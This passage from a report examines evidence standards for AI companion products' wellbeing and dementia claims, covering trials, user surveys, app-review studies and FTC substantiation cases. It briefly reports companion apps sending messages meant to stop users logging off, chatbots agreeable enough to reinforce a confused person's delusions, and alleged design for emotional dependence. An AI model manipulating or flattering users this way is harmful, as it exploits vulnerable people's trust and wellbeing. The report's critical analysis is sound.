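Trials run by researchers independent of the seller guard against bias that the other safeguards miss. Simons and colleagues accept that a company often has to run the first studies itself, but they would treat its claims as tentative until several independent groups have confirmed them. An official endorsement doesn't always mean that independent researchers did the studies. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates educational programs, endorsed seven studies of Fast ForWord without reservation, and the company that sells Fast ForWord had written six of them.

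Simons and colleagues treat some flaws as much worse than others:

| Flaw in the trial | What the trial can show | Use in advertising |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline test, no control group or no random assignment | Nothing about whether the product caused the change | None |
| Control group that did nothing, no preregistration, too few participants, or a benefit in one unplanned subgroup | A tentative result at most | None without stronger evidence |
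| Control group with different expectations, vague preregistration, or self-ratings by people who know what they received | Some evidence, which later work may overturn | Only if the company states the limitation |

Blinding is rarely possible in trials of companions, so almost every trial will have at least one flaw from the bottom row. Simons and colleagues would still let a company advertise such a trial if it stated the limitation, so a companion maker can meet their standard, though it is demanding.

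### Testing the product that is on sale

Even a perfect trial is little use to a buyer if it tested a different product. Some brain training companies cited research on other companies' programs. Simons and colleagues say such research provides "no direct support" for a company's own program, and they compare citing it to a drug company promoting its pill with trials of another, perhaps related, drug.

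De Freitas makes the same demand of AI companions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* summarises his 2025 article on dementia, which calls for regulators to oversee companions marketed to older adults. He wants trials of the actual products on sale, and scrutiny of marketing that blurs the line between wellbeing support and medical treatment. Yet his own experiments suggest that an empathetic chatbot relieves loneliness in healthy adults about as well as a conversation with a stranger.

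His work also gives a reason to test the exact product. Some companion apps send messages designed to stop users from logging off, and many chatbots are so agreeable that they might reinforce a confused person's delusions. A chatbot built for a trial might do neither, so the trial could miss harm that a commercial product causes.

### NewDays and the I-CONECT trial

NewDays charges $99 a month for Sunny, which leads people through reminiscence and memory exercises, and bills separately for video visits with clinicians. In *Could dementia patients benefit from an AI companion?*, Smith quotes the company's website, which claims that the program can "delay decline and improve quality of life" and is supported by evidence from "more than 500 clinical trials and papers." None of those trials had tested Sunny when Smith wrote in 2025. The chief executive, Babak Parviz, said that Sunny's conversations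 were similar to a human's and that his team was "pretty confident" of comparable results, but he provided no data.

NewDays relies most on a trial called I-CONECT. It holds an exclusive licence to the trial's protocol, and Hiroko Dodge, the Harvard neurology professor who led the trial, advises the company.

In *Targeting Socially Isolated Older Adults*, Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 186 isolated people aged 75 or over to two groups. Of these people, 100 had mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia). One group talked with human interviewers by video for half an hour, four times a week, over six months. The other got a short weekly phone call. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, the conversation group finished nearly 2 points ahead on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test of memory, attention and other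 abilities. The effect size was 0.73, far above the 0.26 that Lumos Labs reported when it compared its games with crosswords.

This is a promising result from a fairly careful trial. The researchers published their protocol, named their main outcome and kept the testers unaware of who was in which group. But the protocol, *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) in Socially Isolated Adults*, set a target of 320 participants, and the researchers recruited 186. The control group was also a poor match. It had about ten minutes of contact a week, compared with two hours for the conversation group, and only the conversation group received a computer and internet service. The trial therefore can't show whether the conversations themselves produced the benefit.

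A bigger gap between I-CONECT and Sunny is that I-CONECT's participants talked to people. De Freitas told Smith that talking to an AI companion could produce different results. Frank Poulsen, a 72-year-old customer, sometimes tells Sunny the same story twice, and his wife likes that "Sunny has no judgment". That must make the conversations more comfortable. But keeping up with a person who notices repetition may be part of what exercised the minds of I-CONECT's participants, and nobody has tested this.

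NewDays could reply that its clinicians provide the human contact, but the AI, which is untested, may be the largest part of the program. One of the company's investors writes in Madrona's *NewDays* that the AI takes on "95% of the work" that has made such treatment scarce.

NewDays' customers also differ from I-CONECT's participants. NewDays offers its program to people with mild to moderate dementia, but I-CONECT did not include people with dementia, as Ability News' *Can AI Really Hold Back Dementia?* points out. Poulsen has mild cognitive impairment, not dementia, but would still have been too young to take part.

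Descriptions of I-CONECT also overstate its results. According to Fierce Healthcare's launch report, conversations with "a trained clinician" reduced loneliness and isolation. But Dodge and colleagues call the conversation partners interviewers, and they report that social satisfaction improved in both groups. Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?* adds that even people who got only the weekly call felt more connected. So the trial gives little reason to think that long conversations relieve loneliness better than a ten-minute phone call. The claim about isolation has better support, since the conversation group's social interactions became more frequent relative to the control group's.

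The size of the benefit is equally unclear. NewDays tells the public that the top participants delayed decline by six months or more. Dodge and colleagues give that figure for the 30% who responded best, and a buyer can't know whether she would be one of them. The Global Coalition on Aging's *Reinventing Dementia Care* describes the gain of nearly 2 points as "equivalent to reversing close to a decade of cognitive ageing". Both conversions might be defensible, because people with impairment decline faster than healthy people, but they would lead a buyer to expect very different benefits.

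NewDays now has results from its first nine patients. According to a Global Coalition on Aging article, the company says their symptoms progressed more than a year later than expected, on average. The article mentions no control group, so the company presumably had to estimate how fast these patients would have declined without the program. With nine patients, one or two who would have stayed stable anyway could account for much of the average delay. Parviz says only that the program can push back symptoms by a year or more "in the best cases".

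A much better test began in March 2026. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Supported Cognitive Rehabilitation for Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes this trial by the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, and Power's *AI-Supported Cognitive Rehabilitation for Mild Cognitive Impairment* lists NewDays as a collaborator. The researchers plan to randomly assign 130 people to either usual care or a year of daily AI sessions plus regular video appointments with a clinician.

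A good result would support a claim for the whole package in people with mild cognitive impairment. It wouldn't show that Sunny had contributed anything, because the clinicians, who see patients every two weeks for the first six months, might account for all of the benefit. A third group with clinicians and no AI would have shown whether Sunny added anything. Until there are results, under the strict rule, NewDays could say that conversations with people improved test scores in one trial, and that nobody yet knows whether conversations with Sunny do the same.

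### Objections to the strict rule

The most common objection is that trials cost too much for small firms. The I-CONECT trial drew on three NIH grants and still fell well short of its recruitment target, while NewDays raised $7 million in its seed round. A large company could afford to show that a mediocre product works, while a small company with a better one couldn't make the claim. Simons and colleagues reply that researchers who can't afford the best methods should "restrict their claims and conclusions accordingly", and they want public agencies to pay for more independent tests. That doesn't remove the unfairness, but if every firm may make the claim without a trial, buyers can't tell which product is better, and the small firm with the good product gains little.

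Another objection is that the product will have changed by the time the results arrive. Tundra Space's *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Augmented Cognitive Rehabilitation in Mild Cognitive Impairment* gives December 2027 as the Kaiser trial's completion date, 21 months after it started. The model behind a chatbot may change several times in that period, so companies will need a way to decide which updates call for a new test. But a company that relies on studies of other interventions can't easily make this objection, because if a model update makes a trial out of date, replacing a human interviewer with a chatbot surely does too. The objection also applies to older testimonials and pilot surveys.

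Finally, people who volunteer for trials may differ from customers. The Kaiser trial excludes people with serious mental illness and those already in psychotherapy with a Kaiser clinician, although some of them would probably buy a companion. Staff also check on participants, who may therefore keep using a product that ordinary customers would abandon after a week. The trial could then overstate the benefit to the public. Researchers can fix this by recruiting people who are already signing up for the product, excluding few of them, and counting those who stop using it.

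## The case for accepting less than a trial

A family that wrongly believes an AI program can slow dementia may lose money and months it can't get back, while someone who wrongly believes a chatbot will be good company loses an evening and perhaps a subscription fee. The strict rule still requires a trial of both products if the chatbot's maker also claims that its users feel better.

Critics of the strict rule argue that the proof required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Separately, they argue that users already know whether a companion helps them.

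### Matching the proof to the stakes

The first view, proportionality, is that a modest claim about a cheap, low-risk product needs less proof than a medical claim. People already reason this way about most things they buy. A café owner doesn't need a trial to call her tea soothing, because a customer who disagrees loses only the price of a cup.

A simple calculation shows why this is sensible. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G what a buyer gains by acting on it if it's true, and L what she loses if it's false. Buyers are better off on average if the company makes the claim whenever

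pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

Suppose, with invented values, that an app offers to cheer people up after a bad day, and that the gain if this claim is true (G) is 20 and the loss if it is false (L) is 10. The claim then does more good than harm if it is more than 33% likely to be true. For an app that offers to treat depression, the loss could include months without effective treatment. If L is 1,000 and G is 200, the threshold rises to 83%. A plausible mechanism and a decent survey might get the first company past its threshold, but the second would probably need trials.

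The best scientific support for grading evidence comes from research on brain training. In *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement*, Green, Bavelier and colleagues (2019) tried to settle what counts as good method in a field that had argued about it for years. The 48 signatories included Susanne Jaeggi, who ran the 2008 memory experiment, and Torkel Klingberg, the founder of Cogmed. The signatories argue that four kinds of study serve different purposes, so a single standard for all of them makes no sense. The last column applies their scheme to an imaginary companion for widowed people.

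| Kind of study | What it asks | Comparison group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can people use the product, and do they keep using it? | Not required | Do people in their seventies still open the app after a month? |
| Mechanism | How does it work? | The same activity without the supposed active ingredient | Does a companion that remembers earlier chats comfort people more than one that forgets them? |
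| Efficacy | Does it cause the benefit under controlled conditions? | A convincing placebo activity, plus a group that carries on as usual | Are people who use it exactly as instructed less lonely than both other groups? |
| Effectiveness | Does it help in ordinary life? | Life as usual, or the standard treatment if there is one | Are people who get the app, and use it as they please, less lonely than those who don't? |

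The last row makes things easier for a companion maker. Simons and colleagues treat a trial whose control group did nothing as tentative evidence at most. Green and colleagues consider life as usual the right comparison for an effectiveness study, because the practical question is whether using the product is a better use of people's time than what they would otherwise do. A company wouldn't need to invent a dummy chatbot. It also wouldn't have to work through the four kinds in order, since Green and colleagues suggest that researchers might start with effectiveness when a product is already widely used, as AI companions are.

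With this comparison, any expectation effect counts as part of the benefit. Green and colleagues don't think that is always a mistake. They cite pain research in which some patients felt better even after doctors told them their treatment was a placebo. Similarly, a widow who feels comforted partly because she expected to be is still comforted. Whether expectation can produce lasting gains is a separate question, on which Green and colleagues found only a few brain-training studies, with mixed results.

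They also concede that randomised trials are poorly suited to fast-changing technology. A good trial usually takes three to five years, and freezing a digital product for that long could mean missing chances to improve it. One solution they suggest is to judge a product partly by the principle behind it, so that a new design doesn't always need a new trial. But a sound principle doesn't guarantee the result people care about. Green and colleagues give the example of drugs that lower blood pressure or heart rate without reducing the risk of death.

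The paper gives less support to a company that wants to advertise a benefit on weak evidence. Green and colleagues write that feasibility studies "will not be conclusive" and that everyone who discusses them should emphasise this. For efficacy and effectiveness studies behind claims of real-world impact, they want researchers to preregister the design and report every outcome. Their scheme allows small, loose studies when researchers have good reasons for them, but it doesn't justify a company's claim that its product makes people less lonely when nobody has compared users with anyone else.

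### Users as the authority on how they feel

The second argument applies to ambitious claims as well as modest ones. If a man says he feels less alone since he started talking to Replika, a researcher with a questionnaire has no better access to his feelings than he does, because the questionnaire collects his own reports. It seems both arrogant and confused to tell him that his relief doesn't count until a trial confirms it.

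Many of these users also have few alternatives. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, note that two-thirds of people with a known mental disorder never seek professional help. At more than 350 American and Canadian institutions, only 20% of students sought counselling in 2019. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* covers 59 Replika users, of whom 14 had started using it because they were lonely. One, a 22-year-old man, had been alone in a hospital, and a trial that would report in three years would have been no use to him.

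If companions do help such people, delay does harm. Suppose a companion would spare 100,000 people one month of loneliness each year. Waiting three years for proof would mean 300,000 more months of loneliness, and nobody would notice, because the people affected wouldn't know that a companion could have helped them.

Versions of this view are common among users, developers and researchers. Users credit their companions with real changes, and one told Maples and colleagues that they had "learned with Replika to be more empathetic and human". Developers rely on it when they offer customers' feelings as proof, as Intuition Robotics did with ElliQ's "proven outcomes". In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree that a randomised trial would be ideal, but call randomisation "neither practical nor ethical" for companions. They argue that people adopt these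 products for personal reasons, and that assigning people a companion would override that choice and create an artificial situation.

The argument about delay is weaker than it looks, because the strict rule leaves the product on sale. The man in hospital could still have downloaded Replika, but without the company's assurance that it relieves loneliness. Losing that assurance matters, since some people who would benefit won't try a companion unless someone tells them it might help, but it matters much less than losing the product would.

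Trials are practical, as the French experiment and the Flourish trial show. The ethical objection is also weak when the participants are volunteers who want a companion and some of them agree to wait for it. But Yuan and colleagues are right that people who choose a companion for themselves may respond differently from people who get one from a researcher.

### What Replika's students reported

Maples and colleagues provide the most striking evidence for the users' view. In late 2021 they emailed people chosen at random from a list of Replika users and surveyed 1,006 students aged 18 or over who had used the app for more than a month. Each spent 40 to 60 minutes answering questions, 13 of them open-ended, and received a $20 gift card. The researchers sorted the written answers into types of benefit.

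About half the students (501) described Replika as a friend or companion that was always available, didn't judge them or was good to talk to. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% described changes in how they acted or thought, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. In all, 63.3% reported at least one benefit.

Thirty students, or 3%, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it was "solely responsible for me not taking my own life." If even three of the thirty are right, preventing those attempts matters more than any improvement in mood scores. The researchers hadn't asked about suicide, so other students may have had the same experience and not mentioned it.

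Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, name a Stanford institute as the funder, so the study wasn't company marketing. They also warn that, because of selection bias, the positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such chatbots work.

That bias is severe, since the survey left out anyone who had given up on Replika within a month. It is worse for claims about suicide, because a survey can't reach anyone who turned to Replika in a crisis and then died. Maples and colleagues themselves cite a newspaper report in which a widow says her husband would still be alive without his conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Her testimony is the same kind of evidence as the students', so anyone who accepts theirs has to take hers seriously too.

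The sample also fits the argument about access less well than it first appears. Many of the students were poor and 90% were lonely, but 90% also perceived medium or high support from other people. So most of them had people to turn to, although Replika may have helped some of them feel more supported.

Even a perfectly representative survey would leave a harder problem, because respondents can't know what would have happened without the app. The student who credits Replika with saving their life might have survived anyway if the crisis had passed or a friend had called. Replika at the time also referred users to a crisis line when they typed words associated with suicide, so the referral may have helped more than the companionship did.

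Users can judge some causes better than others. If a woman has felt miserable all afternoon, feels better ten minutes into a chat, and finds this happens week after week, she has fairly good reason to credit the chat. She could get better evidence by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to open the app, but she can't use that test to find out how the past six months of use have affected her.

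The same product may also both help and harm people. Every Replika user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) reported mental health benefits, and many felt immediate relief. About a third of users across the study's two chatbots also reported bad effects, including shame about the relationship. Maples and colleagues found only isolated complaints, including one from a student who felt dependent on Replika. The difference may come from whom the researchers interviewed or what they asked, but either way a count of benefits alone would mislead a buyer.

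### What app reviews add

App reviews could fill one gap in the survey, because people who give up on an app can still review it. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI from May 2023 to September 2025. About a quarter gave one or two stars.

Few of the unhappy reviewers seem to have written about their wellbeing. They mainly complained about content filters, trouble logging in, advertisements, technical faults and worse conversations, and a common phrase was "bring back old C.AI". A smaller group mentioned mental health and warned about addiction. The average rating moved by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, so a rating may partly reflect the latest update. Munira and Manikonda examined the wording of only the negative reviews, so they can't tell how many people felt helped. They also point out that reviewers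 may not represent users in general.

Positive reviews have similar limits. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined small sets of reviews of five companion apps and found that technical problems were the most common issue. Some reviewers praised the apps' realism, including one who wrote that Replika "feels your emotions". That is a reason to enjoy the app, but a person can enjoy an app for months without any improvement in their wellbeing.

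Researchers can also read too much into reviews. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) used a computer to group reviews by vocabulary and interpreted one group, with words such as "chat", "friendly" and "text", as a sign of possible over-reliance. Those words could just as easily come from contented users who don't rely on the app. A company that treated them as proof of reduced loneliness would also be reading too much into them.

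### The Reddit study

Yuan and colleagues tried to compare companion users with similar people who didn't use one, a comparison that surveys and reviews lack. They found users by searching the main Replika forum on Reddit for phrases such as "my Replika", then collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people from forums about films and cute animals.

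To make the groups comparable, the researchers estimated each person's probability of belonging to the Replika group, called a propensity score, from how often they had posted, which words they had used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. They compared people only with others who had similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika posters, 5,657 people in one comparison group and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of the other two.

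They then compared how much each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If loneliness falls by 1 point in the group being studied and 3 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 2 points more loneliness, even though both groups improved. Software trained on posts from a forum for lonely people estimated how much of each person's writing expressed loneliness, and a similar program looked for suicidal thoughts. The table gives the average change in each group on the study's scale.

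| Expressed in posts | Replika | Other chatbots | Voice assistants | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.43 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.17 |

The Replika posters did worse than all three comparison groups on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. But Yuan and colleagues call the overall results mixed. Replika posters also wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working through difficult feelings.

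The Replika posters' loneliness barely changed, and the gap appeared because everyone else's fell, so the loneliness result doesn't show that Replika made people lonelier. Matching alone can produce that pattern through regression to the mean. If Replika users are lonelier than average, a film fan who matches one of them is probably having an unusually lonely year, while the Replika user may be having a normal one.

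Other explanations are possible. Someone may join a Replika forum because of a divorce that her earlier posts gave no sign of. Or she may write about loneliness more often because the forum discusses it, not because she feels lonelier. The researchers also dated each person's start from the first forum post, not the first use of Replika. If Replika had already helped someone for six months by then, the improvement would count as part of the "before" period.

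Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and they accept that their study can't establish true causality. People who post about their companions are also probably more attached to them than most users. The study is a good reason to run a trial that looks for harm as well as benefit, but it isn't enough on its own to support an advertisement or a warning label.

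The study also included interviews with 18 companion users, and one of them shows why a user's verdict can be hard to interpret. A woman aged 18 to 24 said that Replika had helped her understand herself and "change for the better". She also saw little need for friends, because "Replika is enough for me". Yet she had tried to put human contact first and kept ending up in bed, chatting with Replika. A company writing an advertisement and a critic could both quote her truthfully by choosing different remarks.

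### Where proportionality becomes a loophole

With evidence of this kind, a company can report what users said and who they were. Luka could truthfully write that, in a 2021 survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month, 63% described some benefit and 37% described none. It couldn't use the survey to claim that Replika reduces loneliness, let alone prevents suicide. A company with a feasibility study could report how many participants were still using the app after a month.

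Even an accurate description can mislead readers who take it to mean more than it says. Green and colleagues complain that the NIH's broad definition of a clinical trial would cover a study of whether older adults can learn to use a joystick. If the adults learned, someone might read about a "successful clinical trial" and assume that it had found a health benefit.

"Wellness" wording creates a similar gap. Under American rules as Green and colleagues described them in 2019, the Food and Drug Administration, which checks the safety and efficacy of medical products, would regulate a brain training program sold to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but probably not the same program sold to sharpen a healthy mind. It is reasonable to regulate riskier products more strictly, but here a company can come under the looser rules by rewriting its advertisement, even though the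 program, its effects and some of its buyers will be the same.

As De Freitas pointed out, gentle wording still attracts people who are ill. A false claim may keep them from seeking treatment, as well as losing them the price of a subscription, which puts them much closer to the 83% threshold in the earlier example than to the 33% one. A low price also doesn't show that a product is safe. If a companion with 20 million users seriously harmed one in a thousand, it would harm 20,000 people, and a survey of contented users or a set of five-star reviews probably wouldn't reveal it.

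Proportionality therefore works only if the evidence comes from people like the buyers and tests what they understand the claim to mean. A company could learn what buyers understand by showing its advertisement to a few hundred likely customers and asking what they expect the app to do. If most of them expect to be less lonely in six months, the company needs evidence about loneliness after six months, however gentle the advertisement's wording.

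## What regulators have required and enforced

American advertising law also starts from what buyers take an advertisement to mean. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices most US advertising, enforces a statute that bans deceptive practices but doesn't mention evidence. The FTC still requires evidence, called substantiation, because it reasons that a company that makes a factual claim implies that it has good grounds for it. If the company has none, it has misled people, even if the product later turns out to work.

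### From an advertisement to the proof it needs

The first step is to establish what the advertisement claims. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which its staff published in 2022, bases this on the impression the whole advertisement leaves on reasonable people in its intended audience, regardless of what the company meant. If an advertisement has two reasonable readings, the company needs evidence for both. Intuition Robotics might therefore have to support both the stronger and the more modest reading of its claim that ElliQ "reduced loneliness by 95%".

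Cautious wording and disclaimers give companies limited protection. According to the guidance, words such as "may" and "helps" don't convey that the evidence is weak, and buyers tend to take "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. In one of its examples, a phone app is sold as an acne treatment with an equally prominent notice that it is for entertainment only. The notice doesn't cancel the treatment claim because it contradicts it. Wysa's page for employers is somewhat similar, with a claim of clinical proof and a disclaimer about clinical advice. The contradiction there is less clear, though, because an app might ease depression without giving clinical advice.

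The rule doesn't cover slogans that are too vague to be factual claims, which lawyers call puffery. Replika's "always on your side" might count as puffery by itself, but probably not beside pictures of a miserable woman who becomes cheerful after a week with the app.

Second, the company must have its evidence before the advertisement appears. If it advertises in January that its companion reduces loneliness, but doesn't get a good trial result until June, the January advertisement was still deceptive.

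The third step is to decide how much evidence is enough. FTC staff consider the type of product and claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the cost of testing it, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would expect. This is close to the proportionality view, but staff also want stronger evidence when buyers can't easily judge the result for themselves. This can happen when a condition varies naturally or could improve with a placebo, and both are true of loneliness and low mood.

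Health claims must be backed by "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means research that experts have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. There must be enough of it, of high enough quality, to support the claim given everything else known. Staff say this will generally require randomised controlled trials in people. They also expect researchers to analyse everyone they randomised, find a benefit large enough to matter, and follow people for as long as the company says the effect lasts.

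The FTC says in its guidance that surveys of users are "never sufficient" to support claims about a health product's effects. In one of its examples, a supplement maker claims dramatic improvements in memory and accurately reports that more than 75% of its customers noticed an improvement, but the advertisement still doesn't meet the FTC's standard. Luka could therefore violate that standard by truthfully reporting how many students said Replika had helped them, if readers took this to mean that Replika would help them too. On this point the FTC is much closer to the strict rule than to proportionality.

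In another example from the guidance, a company advertises its brain-training program by quoting a respected medical institution's advice to keep mentally active. The quotation is accurate, but the company still needs trials of its own program. A companion maker that quotes official warnings about loneliness and then offers its app as the answer would likewise need trials of that app.

It isn't clear whether a claim to reduce loneliness counts as a health claim. The guidance covers health-related apps, but loneliness isn't an illness, and a company could argue that its companion is more like a book club than a drug. It would still need a reasonable basis for the claim, though perhaps not a randomised trial. A company that also mentions anxiety or depression in its advertising would find that argument harder to make.

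### What Lumos Labs agreed to

The FTC applied these principles to brain training in January 2016. Lumos Labs had told people that playing Lumosity games for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, could help them reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". It had also bought hundreds of search keywords related to memory and dementia, so people searching for Alzheimer's disease might see its ads. Subscriptions cost from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life.

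The FTC charged Lumos Labs with making unfounded claims about performance, ageing and illness, and with falsely claiming that studies had proved these benefits. It also objected to some testimonials because the company had collected them through contests and hadn't told readers. The prizes, which included an iPad, a lifetime subscription and a trip to San Francisco, gave customers a reason to exaggerate.

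The company settled at once. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) sets different requirements for different claims:

| Claim | What the company must have |
|---|---|
| Better performance at school, at work or in athletics | Human trials of the product itself, run by qualified researchers, that are randomised, adequately controlled and blinded as far as practicable |
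| Delay of, or protection against, age-related decline, including dementia | The same |
| Less impairment from a health condition such as ADHD or stroke | The same |
| Any other benefit, including better performance on everyday tasks | Objective research by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable |
| A study's results, or a statement that science has proved a benefit | An accurate account of the research |

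The fourth row is looser because it doesn't mention randomisation. Surveys may still fall short, because the research must meet the standards of the relevant field, and many psychologists would expect a randomised trial for a claim about everyday tasks. But the FTC would need expert witnesses to prove that a trial was necessary, whereas for the first three rows it could point to the order.

The trial Lumos Labs published in 2015 shows how the tiers work. It was randomised and had an active control group, as the strictest claims require. But the researchers didn't measure school marks or job performance, so it couldn't support claims about either. It might have supported a modest claim about test scores.

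The order binds only Lumos Labs and its two founders, but it suggests how the FTC might treat claims about AI companions. A claim that a companion delays dementia would fall in the group with the strictest requirements, while reducing loneliness looks more like one of the "other" benefits. The phrase about blinding would also suit companion trials, because it doesn't require researchers to hide the chatbot from its users. They could still keep the people who score the tests from knowing who got the chatbot.

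The court entered a $50 million judgment, but the company had to pay only $2 million because the FTC accepted that it couldn't afford the rest. The remainder would become due if the company had misstated its finances. At $14.95 each, $2 million equals about 134,000 monthly subscriptions, a small number for a service with more than 70 million members, though many probably never paid. The company also had to tell certain subscribers about the case and give them an easy way to stop automatic renewal.

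Lumos Labs and its founders neither admitted nor denied the allegations. No court reviewed the trials and found the advertisements false, so the order is evidence of what the FTC wanted and what one company would accept, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of others.

### How the FTC lost its quickest route to refunds

The FTC brought the Lumosity case under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, the FTC also used that section to obtain money for customers. In 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that section 13(b) allows courts to stop a practice but not to order refunds.

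The FTC can still recover money, but it takes longer because the agency usually has to win a case in its own administrative process first. It must then ask a court for refunds and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This is hard to prove when a company has only overinterpreted a weak trial. The agency can also seek penalties from companies that break an existing order.

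Companies can still agree to pay. In July 2026, the maker of TruHeight, a supplement advertised as making children taller, accepted an order to pay $750,000 (Stern, 2026, *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*). But a company has less reason to offer a large sum if it knows the FTC would struggle to win refunds in court. State attorneys general can often seek money under state law, so their role has grown.

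### How much proof the courts have required

POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, had spent more than $35 million on research and sponsored over a hundred studies, much more than most companion makers. The FTC still found in 2013 that its advertisements made misleading claims about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. For instance, the company promoted a 30% reduction in arterial plaque from a study of 19 people, although a later trial of 289 people found no significant difference at the end.

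The FTC ordered POM to have at least two randomised trials before claiming that a product treats or prevents disease. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of deception but struck down the two-trial requirement. The court accepted that the FTC could require one trial, but thought that always requiring a second might keep useful, truthful information from the public and so restrict commercial speech more than the Constitution allows.

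Bayer won a different argument that same year, in a federal court in New Jersey. Under a 2007 order, it had agreed to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about its supplements. The government later accused it of violating the order by advertising a probiotic for occasional constipation, diarrhoea, gas and bloating without the kind of randomised trial the government's expert considered necessary. The judge ruled for Bayer because the order hadn't mentioned such trials, and the government couldn't use an expert to add the requirement afterwards.

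The judge decided only what Bayer's order required, in a case where the government was asking the court to hold the company in contempt. Companies sometimes cite the ruling as proof that supplement claims don't need trials, but it doesn't establish that. The lesson for regulators is to spell out the evidence they want, as the Lumosity order does for the claims it treats most strictly.

The longest dispute concerns Prevagen, a supplement that Quincy Bioscience advertised as improving memory. Unlike many sellers, the company had run a placebo-controlled trial, with 218 participants and nine computerised tests of mental ability. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged in a January 2017 complaint that Prevagen did no better than the placebo on any of the nine tests. The researchers then ran more than 30 further analyses of smaller groups of participants, and a few favoured Prevagen.

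Even a useless product would be expected to show a few favourable results across many analyses. With 30 independent analyses at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Prevagen's analyses overlapped, so this figure is only a guide. The booster result in the ACTIVE trial has a milder form of the same problem.

A district judge dismissed the Prevagen complaint in 2017, but an appeals court revived it in February 2019. The appeals judges found it plausible that the company's own clinical trial contradicted its advertising, according to CSPI, a consumer group that had tried to advise the court on subgroup analyses.

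Mondaq's *Cognitive Dissonance* reports that the jury in the 2024 trial found that all eight Prevagen statements it considered lacked scientific support, but that only two were materially misleading, which New York's consumer law also requires for liability. An order published by Justia identifies those two as the claims that Prevagen "reduces memory problems associated with aging" and that it was clinically shown to do so. The judge then banned all eight statements nationwide. A company that makes an unsupported claim can therefore be liable under one statute but not another.

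Neither the FTC nor New York had won any money by that stage. A judge had dismissed the FTC's request for money because of the Supreme Court's ruling, and the trial court had refused New York's. According to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), the state appealed that refusal, while Quincy Bioscience argued that a New York law couldn't justify a nationwide ban. The appeals court heard both sides in February 2026, more than nine years after the complaint.

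### The guidance in force in December 2026

The 2022 guidance is still in place, but it is FTC staff advice without the force of law. It replaced a 1998 guide for supplement makers, and advertising lawyers objected at once. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the earlier guide called randomised trials the most reliable evidence, while the new one treats them as the only acceptable evidence. Lawyers writing on JD Supra make a related complaint, that the FTC used to accept whatever evidence experts in the field considered adequate.

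The 2022 guidance accepts good observational research where trials aren't feasible and experts consider it an acceptable substitute. Its example is a claim that a supplement protects eyesight into old age, which would take at least ten years to test. A companion maker could rarely use this exception, because researchers have already run randomised trials of chatbots that took only a few weeks.

Xlear, which sells a sinus product, took the objection to court. The FTC had sued it over health claims and then dropped the case in March 2025. Xlear asked a federal court in Utah to declare that the FTC Act doesn't require companies to substantiate their claims or, failing that, doesn't require randomised trials. It relied partly on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that stopped judges from deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

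Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*, report that the judge dismissed the case without ruling on these arguments, because nobody was accusing Xlear of anything at the time and the guidance "is not an order compelling the regulated entity to do anything". The FTC therefore kept its guidance. Gordon and colleagues expect another company to raise the *Loper Bright* argument when the FTC sues it, and they advise advertisers to follow the guidance in the meantime.

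The FTC might also withdraw the 2022 guidance itself. Later in 2026 it rescinded a 2021 statement about data breaches at health apps. That didn't change the rules on health claims, but one reason the agency gave in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* was a general policy against unnecessary guidance, which critics could easily cite against the 2022 guidance. If the FTC withdrew it, companies would still need evidence, because that requirement comes from earlier cases and policy statements, but they would lose the detailed explanation of what evidence counts.

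### Actions against companion makers

Only some official action against AI companions concerns claims that they improve wellbeing. Much of it concerns children's safety, and some concerns chatbots that pose as professionals.

Campaigners made the clearest challenge to a benefit claim. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They accused its maker, Luka, of making unsupported health claims, misrepresenting research, using fake testimonials and designing the product to make people emotionally dependent. These accusations are close to the charges against Lumos Labs. But anyone can complain to the FTC, which doesn't have to act, and no case against Luka appears to have followed.

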